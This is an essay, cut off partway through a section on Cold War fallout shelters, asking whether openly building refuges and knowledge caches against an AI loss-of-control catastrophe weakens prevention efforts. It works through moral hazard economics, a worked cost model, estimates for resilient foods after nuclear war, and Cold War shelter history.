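# Does Visible Preparation for an AI Catastrophe Weaken Efforts to Prevent It?

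## Prevention, preparedness and the two worries about visible shelters

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence want to prepare in case efforts to keep it under human control fail. They propose shelters, food stores and archives of knowledge so that a few survivors could one day rebuild. Critics object that preparing openly may weaken efforts to prevent the catastrophe. People raised versions of this objection against Cold War fallout shelters, and climate researchers have argued over it for years.

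A hypothetical foundation announces a shelter in a remote place, where a hundred people will live in rotation. It buries a vault beside the shelter, containing seeds, hand tools, printed manuals and published AI safety research. The foundation says in its press release that the project is meant to leave someone who can start again if humanity loses control of AI.

Each part of the story has a real counterpart. Karim Jebari's *Existential Risks* (2014) proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are permanently occupied. An online post, *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, plans how to carry research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) through a collapse of civilisation, though one that comes before very powerful AI and has some other cause. *Introducing Bunker in Paradise* announces a private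 business offering shelters with the resources to restart small communities after catastrophes short of extinction. Its founder promises all profits to existential safety, the work of keeping humanity from dying out.

### The terms

Prevention covers measures that lower the probability of a catastrophe. For AI, these include safety testing, rules on development and agreements between states to slow it. Preparedness covers measures that reduce the loss if a catastrophe happens or speed recovery from it. A refuge is a shelter or isolated settlement meant to keep some people alive through a global catastrophe. A knowledge cache is a store of information, seeds or tools for survivors to rebuild with.

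Policy documents tend to use the term "resilience", which covers both prevention and preparedness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, groups resilience measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock, and resisting includes making the shock less likely. Asking whether preparedness undermines prevention requires separating the two.

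The same report gives the usual definition of loss of control: one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people could regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Ross Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts this definition and builds on its distinction between control that can be regained and control that cannot. If people can still regain control at extreme cost, planners can prepare to contain the system and then repair the damage, including damage from the containment itself, which may mean shutting down networks or power. If they cannot, a response plan is useless and only earlier work helps. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats partial loss of control as common in any complex system, and as recoverable if people have built ways to absorb failures, reset and rebuild.

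Recent work on AI risk mostly presents prevention and preparedness as working together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls prevention and resilience complementary objectives and recommends developing, before a crisis, the capacity to recover from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes incident response and resilience as necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult. Both may be right about what a sensible planner should want, but the objection is about how people behave once they can see the preparations.

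### What a refuge promises

A refuge leaves most people as exposed as before. Its advocates promise that a few people will survive and that humanity will recover much later. Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), cited an estimate that a refuge with as few as a hundred permanent residents would significantly improve humanity's chances of survival. He noted that fewer than a hundred founders first populated the Americas and Polynesia. A hundred survivors would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, which he considered a small setback compared with extinction.

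The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, quoted that argument and then examined how often it would apply. He found the expected cost per life saved unimpressive, but the cost per future generation allowed to exist might be very low. The case for refuges therefore rests heavily on how much one values people who do not yet exist. Building one, he wrote, is a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive its initial effects, and that they can then help civilisation recover in a way that people outside could not.

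Most of the disasters on Beckstead's list fail one of these conditions. Earthquakes and hurricanes do too little damage for a refuge to matter. Climate change and supernovae harm the environment for so long that a shelter does not address the problem. Other disasters are "overkill" because they would also kill everyone in the refuge. Beckstead put runaway AI in this group, along with alien invasion, because a powerful hostile force would have little trouble destroying whoever was left. He saw more promise in refuges for global food crises and social collapse, where they could keep a group isolated and well coordinated. But submarine crews, survivalists and more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples already partly serve this purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery*, a funder's assessment of his research, endorsed his conclusion that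 other approaches looked more promising.

Advocates have partly conceded the point about AI. When a working group tried to launch a refuge project in 2022, Linch's *Help us make civilizational refuges happen* pitched it as protection against "non-agentic" sources of risk, which excludes a hostile AI. However, Beckstead's verdict on AI is only a sentence or two long, and it assumes an AI that hunts down survivors. Whether a refuge would help in Gruetzemacher's damaging but recoverable cases is a separate question.

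### Two worries

One worry is that shelters, by making failure less harmful, will reassure the people who decide how hard to work on prevention, and they will work less hard. This happens only if they believe the refuge protects something they care about and their effort depends on how bad failure would be for that thing. Economists can state precisely when the loss of effort outweighs the protection gained. The size of the refuge also matters. A hundred bunks shared among eight billion people give a randomly chosen person a one in eighty million chance of a place, so an ordinary voter seems to have little reason to relax unless she misunderstands the project. A donor who cares most about future generations is more likely to be tempted to relax, because the refuge may seem to protect much of what that donor values.

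The other worry is fatalism, which can arise even if nobody feels safer. When well-informed people build shelters, others may conclude that the builders expect prevention to fail and that further effort is pointless. They may then give up, or defect by dropping a burdensome restraint that made sense only while they expected others to keep to it. For instance, a laboratory that has delayed a product in the hope of an industry-wide agreement might stop waiting.

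Outsiders have drawn this kind of inference in a real case. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI able to reason about as well as a human or better.) The journalist Karen Hao made the remark public in a 2025 book. According to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Sutskever's reason was that governments everywhere would badly want the technology, so its makers would need protection. Others took the remark as a sign of fear of AI itself. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* treats such preparation in its title as a possible reason for alarm, and Spotmedia, a Romanian site, repeated the BBC's comment that people building AI also seem deeply afraid of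 it in *Billionaires in the technology field seem to be preparing for the Apocalypse*. These reactions are evidence that outsiders read shelters as messages and can misread them, but not that anyone worked less on prevention as a result.

A secret shelter shows most clearly that one worry can apply without the other. During the Cold War, the US government built a bunker for members of Congress under the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia, and a journalist exposed it in 1992. Until then, it could reassure the few people who knew about it, but the public could draw no conclusions from it. The invented foundation is the opposite case, because it tells the whole world about its shelter but protects a hundred people, hardly any of whom make decisions about AI.

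A third complaint, often made alongside these two, is about priorities. The AI researcher David Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, holds that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This complaint does not depend on how people react to a shelter, so it would apply even to one nobody had heard of.

### One phrase for several effects

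Much of the literature calls all of this "moral hazard", a phrase from nineteenth-century insurance. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Joseph Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) quotes a commentator who complained in 1885 that the phrase "involves rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Some insurers used it for arson and others for carelessness. Economists later narrowed it to changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer cannot detect, as when an owner skips an expensive fire protection system because the building is insured. In the sense that matters for shelters, moral hazard means taking less care because someone else would bear part of any loss.

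Risk compensation means taking less care because one's own protection has improved. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, point out that this is often a better term than moral hazard, since the person who uses a condom, for example, also decides whether to take the risk. They add that moral hazard applies once a government or other authority provides the protection. A government that builds a bunker for its own leaders and then takes more risks with AI is therefore compensating for risk, whereas it is moral hazard if AI companies become less careful because a foundation has paid for a refuge.

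A protective measure can also raise support for prevention by making the danger more vivid, an effect called risk salience. Joseph Jebari and colleagues give the example of a sea wall, which may make people more willing to burn fossil fuels or may remind them every day that the sea is rising. Wagner and Zizzamia call the favourable response an "inverse moral hazard".

Finally, a signal is a visible act from which others infer what the actor believes or intends, and fatalism is the belief that a bad outcome will come whatever one does. Neither involves insurance, but broad definitions of moral hazard can include both. One climate-specific version, "mitigation deterrence", covers any reason why considering a technology might delay emissions cuts. *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard* (Tsipiras and Grant, 2022) finds the term's use in geoengineering research ambiguous. *Does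 Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, by the legal scholar Albert Lin, and Reynolds's *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard* both draw on studies of moral hazard and of risk compensation. Combining them is reasonable if the only question is whether people reduce their efforts, but it makes it harder to learn why they do, and the remedies depend on the reason. Better information about how few people a refuge protects should help against false reassurance but would do nothing about fatalism.

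Joseph Jebari and colleagues go further, suggesting that talking about moral hazard itself creates moral hazard because it presents the protective measure as a possible substitute for prevention. They did not test this claim.

### Who is watching

Prevention of an AI catastrophe depends on several groups, and the same announcement reaches them all.

| Audience | Its part in prevention | How a shelter might reassure it | How a shelter might discourage it |
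|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Support for regulation | Belief that there is a fallback | Belief that the experts have given up |
| Funders | Money for safety research and policy work | A sense that the worst case is partly covered | A view that prevention is a lost cause |
| AI developers | Testing, restraint, delay | A place in the shelter, or less to answer for | An expectation that rivals will race regardless |
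| Governments | Laws, enforcement, treaties | Bunkers for leaders and their staff | A suspicion that their advisers expect failure |
| Rival states | Keeping to mutual limits | Little, unless they have shelters too | A suspicion that the builder will not keep to the limits |

An effect on one group need not appear in another. Voters might respond to the foundation's announcement by demanding stricter rules, while a developer with a private shelter might care a little less about the outcome. Voters are the easiest group to study because they answer surveys. Far fewer executives or foreign ministries do, and findings about the public are weak evidence of how they would respond. The net effect on prevention also depends on how much influence each group has. If a handful of companies determine how carefully the world builds AI, a small change in their conduct could outweigh a large shift in public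 opinion.

### Why the comparisons come from nuclear war and the climate

Direct evidence on AI is thin, so the debate draws on fields in which people could choose between preventing a danger they had created and reducing its harm. Cold War civil defence is the closest physical match, because governments built real shelters in view of both their own citizens and an armed rival. Switzerland went furthest. According to a survival manual that Beckstead cites, by 1986 it had blast shelters for over 85 per cent of its citizens, and a 1978 law required shelters in all residential buildings or payment of a fee.

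Solar geoengineering means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet without removing greenhouse gases. Wagner and Zizzamia note that early discussions often presented it as an insurance policy against climate catastrophe, which introduced insurance terms into the debate. It is a useful comparison because researchers have run experiments in which they tell people about the technology and then measure their support for mitigation (cutting emissions). Adaptation, which means adjusting societies to warming so that it does less harm, provides a record of what governments have done over decades, which the experiments lack. According to Joseph Jebari and colleagues, the dispute over geoengineering echoes an earlier one over adaptation.

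All of these measures offer protection to whole populations, whereas a refuge would protect only a few people. If Swiss shelters or the prospect of cooling the planet did little to weaken prevention, a refuge for a hundred people should weaken it even less, at least through reassurance. The same reasoning does not apply to fatalism, because people can take a shelter of any size as a sign that catastrophe is unavoidable. A very small one might even be more discouraging, since it implies that its builders have no plan for anyone else.

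## How protection against a loss changes the effort to prevent it

Economists worked out most of the theory behind the reassurance worry by thinking about house fires, car accidents and medical bills. The theory describes when protection against a loss weakens the effort to prevent it, and how much weakening it takes to outweigh the benefit of the protection.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

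*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, 1972) describes two ways to deal with a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection lowers the probability of the loss, and self-insurance lowers its size. Rewiring an old house is self-protection against fire, while installing sprinklers is self-insurance because they limit the damage but don't stop a fire from starting. For a society, prevention is self-protection and preparedness is self-insurance.

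Suppose a fire would cost a homeowner $200,000 and the chance of one is 2 per cent a year. Rewiring would cut the chance to 1 per cent, which is worth an average of $2,000 a year to her. If she already has sprinklers that halve the damage, the same rewiring is worth only $1,000. If rewiring cost $1,500 a year, she would do it only if she had no sprinklers. Rewiring also makes sprinklers less valuable, because they save less money in a house that seldom catches fire. Economists call two goods substitutes when having one makes the other less worth buying, and complements when it makes the other more worth buying.

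Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance from a company is a substitute for self-insurance but can be a complement to self-protection. If the homeowner insures the whole house for a fixed premium, rewiring saves her no money. But if the company inspects the wiring and sets the premium at the expected cost of her claims, rewiring cuts her premium by the full $2,000 a year. Moral hazard therefore depends on whether the price of insurance reflects the care that the customer takes.

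Insurers can encourage customers to be careful by making them bear part of any loss, charging riskier customers more, monitoring how customers behave, or refusing to cover anyone who ignores safety standards. Trout (2025) lists these methods in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which examines whether insurance could make the companies building the most advanced AI more careful. (He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has some commercial interest in the answer.) He finds that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that the coverage creates.

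With a refuge, nobody charges AI companies a premium that goes up when they test their systems less. The hypothetical foundation with its hundred bunks could try something similar, such as barring the staff of any company that drops its safety commitments, but the threat might not be credible. A rescuer who will help everyone in the end cannot make people careful by threatening to refuse, a problem the economist James Buchanan described in 1975 as the Samaritan's dilemma. Kirwan, an economist at the University of Illinois, explains that people who expect the state to bail them out after a hurricane or a financial crisis may take on more risk, for instance by buying less flood insurance.

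### Arrow and Pauly on moral hazard

The modern economic account of moral hazard began with health insurance. Kenneth Arrow observed in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) that the cost of treating an illness depends partly on the choices of patients and doctors, so widespread insurance increases the demand for care. Mark Pauly replied in *The Economics of Moral Hazard* (1968) that a patient who sees the doctor more often because the visit is free is responding to a price, which has little to do with morals. Each extra visit adds almost nothing to her own premium, but when everyone does this, premiums rise, and people may end up paying for care they don't think is worth the money.

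That same year, Arrow replied that behaviour can be both rational and wrong. He thought economies work partly because people trust one another not to exploit every opportunity of this kind.

Pauly and Arrow were writing about what people do after they fall ill, whereas the worry about refuges concerns the care people take beforehand. Pauly's reasoning still applies, because anyone who relaxes their precautions keeps all the benefit of doing so but shares the added risk with everyone else. Arrow's answer also applies, because the head of an AI laboratory who regards safety as a duty might not relax at all, however good the shelter. A model that assumes people only minimise costs will exaggerate the reassurance effect for people like that.

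### A worked model

Suppose a decision-maker, such as a head of government, spends an amount x on prevention. With no spending, the probability of catastrophe is p0. Each additional unit of spending removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains, at a rate k:

p(x) = p0 · exp(−kx)

The catastrophe would cost the decision-maker L. Preparedness removes a share r of that loss, which is the decision-maker's protected share. The decision-maker chooses x to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

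x + p(x) · (1 − r) · L

One more unit of prevention costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by k · p(x) · (1 − r) · L. It is worth buying as long as the reduction is greater than 1, so the decision-maker stops when the two are equal. Rearranging gives the probability that the decision-maker accepts:

p = 1 / (k(1 − r)L)

A larger protected share shrinks the denominator, which raises the accepted probability. With r = 0.5, the denominator halves and the probability doubles.

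Suppose L is 100 billion dollars, p0 is 50 per cent and k is 0.1 per billion, so each billion spent removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk.

| | No shelter | Shelter removes half the decision-maker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on prevention | 16.1 billion | 9.2 billion |
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% | 20% |
| Decision-maker's loss if it happens | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Decision-maker's expected loss | 10 billion | 10 billion |
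| Total expected cost to the decision-maker | 26.1 billion | 19.2 billion |

The expected loss is the same in both columns. The decision-maker takes the whole benefit of the shelter as lower spending on prevention and ends up 6.9 billion better off. People outside the shelter would lose as much as before in a catastrophe, which is now twice as likely.

The doubling depends only on r, as long as the decision-maker still spends something on prevention. In this example, once the shelter removes more than 80 per cent of the loss, the decision-maker spends nothing on prevention and the probability goes back to 50 per cent.

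It also depends on the assumption that every unit of spending removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the returns to prevention diminish faster than that, the effect is weaker. If the probability falls in inverse proportion to spending plus a constant, for example, halving the loss raises the accepted probability by 41 per cent. All-or-nothing measures behave differently. Suppose a treaty would cost the decision-maker 8 billion and cut the probability from 20 to 10 per cent. Without a shelter, the treaty saves 10 billion in expected losses, so it is worth signing. With a shelter that removes 10 per cent of the loss, the treaty saves 9 billion, so it is still worth signing. Once the shelter removes more than 20 per cent, the saving drops below 8 billion and the decision-maker abandons the treaty. Studies of small changes in protection would miss this kind of effect.

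The model also assumes that a dollar is equally valuable in good times and bad, but people who fear ruin value it more when they are poor. For them, spending money on prevention that then fails is especially painful, and having a shelter reduces that pain. This can make preparedness and prevention complements. Solving the model again for such a person shows that this happens when losing a dollar raises the value of each remaining dollar by a larger percentage than spending a dollar on prevention lowers the probability of catastrophe. Under a common assumption about risk aversion (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), the decision-maker in the example would need to have less than 20 billion left after the catastrophe. A family paying for flood defences could be in that position, but a large government choosing an AI safety budget is not, so the substitute case is more relevant for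 governments.

### When society still gains

Relaxing prevention efforts somewhat is sensible, and is harmful only when it goes too far. A government that cared equally about all its citizens, and could protect them all equally well, would also spend less on prevention once it had good shelters, and its citizens would benefit.

The limit comes from a short calculation. Let s be the share of society's total loss that preparedness removes. Society's expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the part of the loss that remains, 1 − s. Preparedness therefore reduces the expected loss as long as it raises the probability by a factor smaller than

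1 / (1 − s)

| Share of society's loss removed (s) | Largest rise in probability before society loses |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% (a doubling) |
| 90% | 900% (ten times the original) |

These are relative increases, so a 1 per cent rise raises a probability from 10 per cent to 10.1 per cent. The formula leaves out the cost of building the shelters and the money saved on prevention, both of which are small compared with the losses from a global catastrophe.

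In the worked model, the probability rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which exceeds the limit whenever r is greater than s. The danger therefore comes from measures that protect decision-makers better than they protect everyone else. A food reserve for a whole population, including its leaders, has an r close to s. A bunker for a cabinet or a board of directors has a large r and an s near zero. A refuge for a hundred strangers removes hardly any of society's loss, but it also gives a prime minister with no place in it little reason to put less effort into prevention.

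Whether a refuge does harm on balance depends on which loss is counted, and people who disagree about refuges may be counting different losses. Suppose a refuge offers a 1 per cent chance that humanity recovers from a catastrophe that would otherwise be final, and the decision-maker cares only about humanity's long-term survival. Then r and s are both 1 per cent. The decision-maker relaxes a little, the probability of catastrophe rises from 10 to 10.1 per cent, and the probability of permanent extinction stays the same. By that standard, the refuge has done no harm. But about 8 billion people are alive today, so a rise of a tenth of a percentage point means 8 million more expected deaths among them, in exchange for a refuge with a hundred places.

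The same reasoning shows why AI companies might take too little care even if no shelters existed. One distortion Trout lists is "judgment-proofness", meaning that a firm cannot pay for damage greater than its assets, so its loss is capped. Another is "charity hazard", where the prospect of a government bailout has a similar effect. In the worked example, a company that could lose only 5 billion of the 100 billion would have no financial reason to spend anything on prevention. It would already behave like a decision-maker with a protected share of 95 per cent, so a public refuge could hardly make it less careful.

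Limited liability does not protect executives' lives, however. If they would die along with everyone else in a loss of control to AI, they have a strong personal reason to be careful. A private bunker that they expected to keep them alive would weaken that reason.

The model has a single decision-maker, but in reality several companies and governments share the work of prevention. The effect of protecting one of them depends on how their efforts combine. If the risk depends on the total they all spend, others can make up for one that relaxes. But if any one careless laboratory can cause the catastrophe, the risk depends largely on the least careful actor, and a single well-protected company that relaxes could raise it for everybody.

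### What the model leaves out

The decision-maker in the model knows exactly how good the shelter is, but real ones may not. Suppose the decision-maker believes the shelter would halve the loss, when in fact it would fail. Spending on prevention falls to 9.2 billion and the probability of the loss rises to 20 per cent, as before, but the loss is still 100 billion. The total expected cost is 29.2 billion, compared with 26.1 billion for a decision-maker who had never heard of the shelter. The false belief therefore hurts even the person who holds it. This matters for AI because nobody knows whether any shelter would work in the worst cases.

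The model also leaves out the objection that shelters take money and attention from prevention. Suppose a donor with a fixed budget moves one billion from prevention to a shelter. In the example this raises the probability of catastrophe by about 10.5 per cent, so the move is justified only if the shelter removes at least 9.5 per cent of society's loss. This threshold doesn't apply if the money would otherwise have gone to an art museum. Critics who raise this objection assume that the money and staff would otherwise have gone to prevention, which is plausible within the small community that works on AI safety and less so elsewhere.

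Finally, a shelter in this model changes only the size of the loss and sends no signal that could alter the decision-maker's beliefs about the danger. If risk salience led the decision-maker to think the catastrophe would be twice as bad, this would cancel the halving of the loss and return the accepted probability to 10 per cent. Fatalism would lower the estimate of k, which raises the accepted probability. A cost-minimising model cannot show which reaction a shelter provokes, because that depends on how people interpret what they see.

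### An estimate for emergency food after a nuclear war

Very few people have tried to estimate how much protection against a global catastrophe would change efforts to prevent it. The main published attempt concerns food after a nuclear war. A full-scale war could put enough smoke into the atmosphere to block sunlight for five to ten years, causing a nuclear winter in which most of the deaths would come from hunger. Some researchers want to prepare "resilient foods" that need little or no sunlight, including mushrooms, seaweed, sugar extracted from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Critics worry that people would be less afraid of nuclear war if there were a plan to feed them.

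Defenders of these foods reply by quoting a calculation from Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (*International Journal of Disaster Risk Reduction*). They define moral hazard as the possibility that awareness of a backup plan for food makes nuclear war more likely or more intense. They think leaders in the heat of a crisis are unlikely to give much thought to hunger in countries that nobody is attacking. Their estimate therefore concerns the size of arsenals, which governments decide on slowly and in peacetime.

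1. In the 1980s, studies of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions. They treat this as an increase of roughly 1,000 per cent.
2. Arsenals shrank by about 20 per cent while the Cold War was still going on. The studies probably contributed, since the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave them as a reason for cutting his own.
3. The last warheads in an arsenal are aimed at places with fewer people and less to burn, so 20 per cent fewer warheads might mean only about 10 per cent less damage.
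4. A 1,000 per cent rise in the perceived harm thus went with a 10 per cent fall in the damage the weapons could do. Dividing one by the other gives an elasticity of 0.01, meaning that a 1 per cent change in perceived harm produces a 0.01 per cent change in the opposite direction.
5. They conclude that moral hazard would cancel about 1 per cent of the benefit of preparing.

The last step is reasonable. If resilient foods removed 30 per cent of the harm, an elasticity of 0.01 would make nuclear war 0.3 per cent more damaging. The net reduction in harm would then be 29.8 per cent, a loss of slightly less than 1 per cent of the benefit.

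The article uses wider ranges because of the uncertainty. In the version of its cost-effectiveness model with inputs chosen by David Denkenberger, the loss of effectiveness is 1 to 10 per cent, with a mean of 4 per cent. In the version with inputs chosen by Anders Sandberg, it is 0.1 to 1 per cent, with a mean of 0.4 per cent, on the grounds that the Soviet Union's bankruptcy partly explains the smaller arsenals. For food shortages of around 10 per cent, which may come from bad weather or volcanic eruptions as well as regional wars, the means are lower, at 2 and 0.04 per cent respectively.

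Denkenberger's version also draws on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, but the survey did not ask about moral hazard. The ranges are therefore the judgement of people who work on resilient foods and have a stake in the answer. (Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes them.)

### Problems with the calculation

The percentages in the fourth step depend on the direction in which the change is measured. A rise from hundreds of millions of deaths to billions is about 900 per cent. A food plan would work in the opposite direction, and a fall from billions to hundreds of millions is 90 per cent. If the arsenals' destructive power then returned to its old level, it would rise by 11 per cent. Dividing 11 by 90 gives an elasticity of 0.12, twelve times the published figure. The elasticity is about 0.05 if calculated with logarithms, which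 give the same answer in both directions.

The 20 per cent figure also has problems. The article's reference for it is a paper about Chinese nuclear forces, a strange choice for a claim that depends mainly on American and Soviet ones. The two superpowers also had other reasons to disarm, since their relations were improving quickly and in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. If these other causes explain most of the reduction, fear of nuclear winter had even less effect than Denkenberger and colleagues suppose, and the true elasticity is lower. But if arsenals would have kept growing without the nuclear-winter studies, the studies had more effect than the 20 per cent fall suggests, and the elasticity is higher.

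A writer on nuclear policy, who had warned that preparing for nuclear winter could make escalation seem less unthinkable, raised a more basic objection. When one of the article's authors quoted the calculation in an online debate, the writer replied that there is no defensible basis for numbers like these. Nobody knows what preparation would have done to nuclear policy during the Cold War, the writer argued, because nobody prepared. Nor can anyone simply assume that fear of a nuclear winter plays no part in a crisis, since it may work unconsciously or through the taboo on using nuclear weapons. The writer admitted that they could not imagine evidence that would remove the worry, and thought that people must fall back on their broader beliefs about how the world works.

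This is a fair criticism of the precise figure, because the historical record contains one episode with no comparison case, and the calculation ignores the crisis decisions that the critic cares most about. But an objection that no evidence could answer is hard to weigh against the benefits of feeding people. The critic did accept that cost-effectiveness estimates can be informative when the results are stark and hold up under large changes in the inputs, and one can apply that test here.

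### Testing the range against the break-even formula

If preparedness removes a share s of the harm and moral hazard cancels a fraction m of that benefit, the implied rise in the risk is exactly m times the break-even rise, which is the largest that society can tolerate. The table uses the average benefit of spending about $100 million on resilient foods, as estimated by each version of the model.

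| | Denkenberger's version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long-term harm removed (s) | 30% | 20% |
| Rise in risk at the mean loss of effectiveness | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Rise in risk at the top of the range | 4.3% | 0.25% |
| Rise at which preparing does net harm | 43% | 25% |

Even the 95th percentile of Denkenberger's range is only a tenth of the break-even rise. Recalculating the elasticity as 0.12 changes little, since moral hazard would then cancel at most about 12 per cent of the benefit. However, the chosen distributions made a finding of net harm practically impossible. Net harm requires a loss of more than 100 per cent, and even Denkenberger's version gives only a one in twenty chance of a loss above 10 per cent. The article also tests which pessimistic inputs would overturn its conclusions, and moral hazard is not one of them, which was inevitable with such a narrow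 range.

The history of nuclear arsenals provides a stronger test of the critic's fear. If food preparations protect leaders about as well as everyone else, they do net harm only if the elasticity is greater than 1. Since the nuclear-winter studies raised the expected death toll about tenfold, an elasticity of 1 would mean that they also held the destructive power of arsenals to about a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. Some scientists hoped for cuts on that scale, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, who worked on the studies and wrote that arsenals would have to shrink to a small percentage of their size (Sagan 1983). Governments made no such cuts during the Cold War. Even if arsenals would otherwise have grown by half, a 20 per cent fall implies an elasticity of only about 0.3.

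Governments responded weakly when nuclear war turned out to be far worse than they had thought, so it seems unlikely they would respond strongly if a food plan made it somewhat less bad. I would not push this too far, because relaxing takes no effort, whereas cutting an arsenal takes years of negotiation. The episode also provides little evidence about a crisis in which leaders have minutes to decide, or about how shelters affect nuclear strategy, where a rival's reaction matters too.

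Defenders of resilient foods also argue that a food plan helps against volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, and that fear does not make an eruption any less likely. Preparing for a disaster cannot weaken prevention if nobody can change the disaster's probability. This argument applies poorly to refuges built specifically for a loss of control to AI, because people cause that danger and can reduce it.

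The other argument is an analogy with seat belts. Some drivers may take more risks when they wear one, but seat belts still save lives overall. The best-known case for the opposite view is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that safer cars had led to more dangerous driving and more pedestrian deaths. Later research on seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found little sign of such an effect. Still, the analogy shows that the people to worry about are those without the protection, since a seat belt protects the driver but not pedestrians.

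A private bunker has the same problem in a more extreme form, even if the elasticity is low. Suppose a bunker halves the loss for the people who decide how carefully the world builds AI, and they respond as weakly as Denkenberger and colleagues estimate for nuclear arsenals, with an elasticity of 0.01. A 10 per cent probability of catastrophe would then rise to about 10.07 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone outside the bunker, that is more than 5 million additional expected deaths, and the bunker gives those people no protection in return.

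## Fallout shelters and the willingness to risk nuclear war

During the Cold War, Americans argued over whether shelters would make nuclear war more likely. On 25 July 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy promised on television to tell every citizen how to protect their family in case of attack. He was thinking of fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws up and the wind carries for hundreds of miles. A fallout shelter surrounds people with enough earth or concrete to block most of the radiation for a couple of weeks. It does little against a nearby explosion, which only a much stronger and more expensive blast shelter can withstand.

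The magazine American Heritage later called the result a national craze and "a spectacular bubble". Newspapers and clergymen debated whether a man could shoot neighbours who tried to force their way into his shelter. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964), a survey that the Office of Civil Defense paid for, reports that within half a year the government had virtually given up on persuading families to build. Officials turned to marking and stocking shelter space in existing buildings, and Congress refused extra money to create more.

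Few families had built a shelter. In a 1962 Michigan State University survey of 3,514 adults, reported by the technology site Gizmodo, 1.4 per cent had a fallout shelter. That would be about 750,000 households nationwide, but historians usually estimate around 200,000 shelters by 1965. Differing definitions of a shelter probably explain much of the gap. Levine and Modell's interviewers visited 76 homes whose owners said they had one. Only half of these shelters met the government's structural standards, thirteen had ventilators and eight had radiation detectors. Some owners had just chosen a part of the house and called it the shelter.

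Critics still thought the programme was dangerous. They feared that leaders who expected their people to survive might take greater risks, that the Soviet Union might see the shelters as preparation for an attack, and that citizens might come to think of nuclear war as survivable.

### The case for shelters

Kennedy preferred to describe fallout shelters as insurance. In *The Atomic American*, a history of how Americans debated their own survival, Robey (2017) notes that Kennedy even used the phrase "survival insurance" and suggests that the word "insurance" made the policy sound less like nuclear strategy. Most people already insured their homes and lives, and few of them thought this made fires more likely.

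The more careful defenders of shelters claimed only modest benefits. In a radio debate reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Farnsworth Holds Shelter-Craze Promotes Defeatism*, George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist and former science adviser to President Eisenhower, called it "complete and utter nonsense" to believe that a shelter would save you. He said a shelter would raise your chances somewhat, and that the country should have shelters if they could reduce casualties.

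Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, gave the argument its best-known form in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He objected to treating every nuclear war as the end of the world. One of his tables ranged from a war that killed 2 million Americans, after which the economy might recover in a year, to one that killed 160 million and set it back a century. Civil defence could reduce the deaths and speed up the recovery, and Kahn concluded that with enough of it most survivors would not envy the dead. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who led civil defence research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worried that if the Soviet Union could evacuate its cities within days and the United States could not, the Soviet government might use that advantage to make demands.

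Defenders also claimed that shelters made war less likely. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin and Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but the promise was hard to believe because the Soviet Union could reply by destroying American cities. If shelters would let most Americans survive, the promise would be more believable and the Soviet Union less likely to test it. The Gaither report, a secret 1957 study for Eisenhower, held that a shelter programme would strengthen American deterrence.

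*National Review* made the same case in 1961, and in doing so conceded the critics' main point. Robey quotes its argument that a president would find it easier to "touch the red button" if shelters had greatly reduced the resulting destruction. The psychologist Erich Fromm accepted that shelters might act as a deterrent, but thought they would also make war more likely.

Both sides therefore agreed that protected leaders would be bolder, but disagreed about how this would affect the chance of war. The yearly chance of war is the chance of a Soviet challenge multiplied by the chance that a challenge ends in war. Suppose these are 20 per cent and 5 per cent, so the chance of war is 1 per cent. If shelters make the president twice as willing to fight, and the chance that a challenge ends in war rises to 10 per cent, they make war less likely only if they also cut the chance of a challenge to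 below 10 per cent. Neither *National Review* nor Fromm had any way to measure either change.

### Would leaders run greater risks?

Time's *Civil Defense* estimated deaths from a thermonuclear attack on 150 cities with thirty minutes to an hour of warning. With no shelters, 160 million people would die. A national system of fallout shelters might cut this to 85 million, and blast shelters to 25 million.

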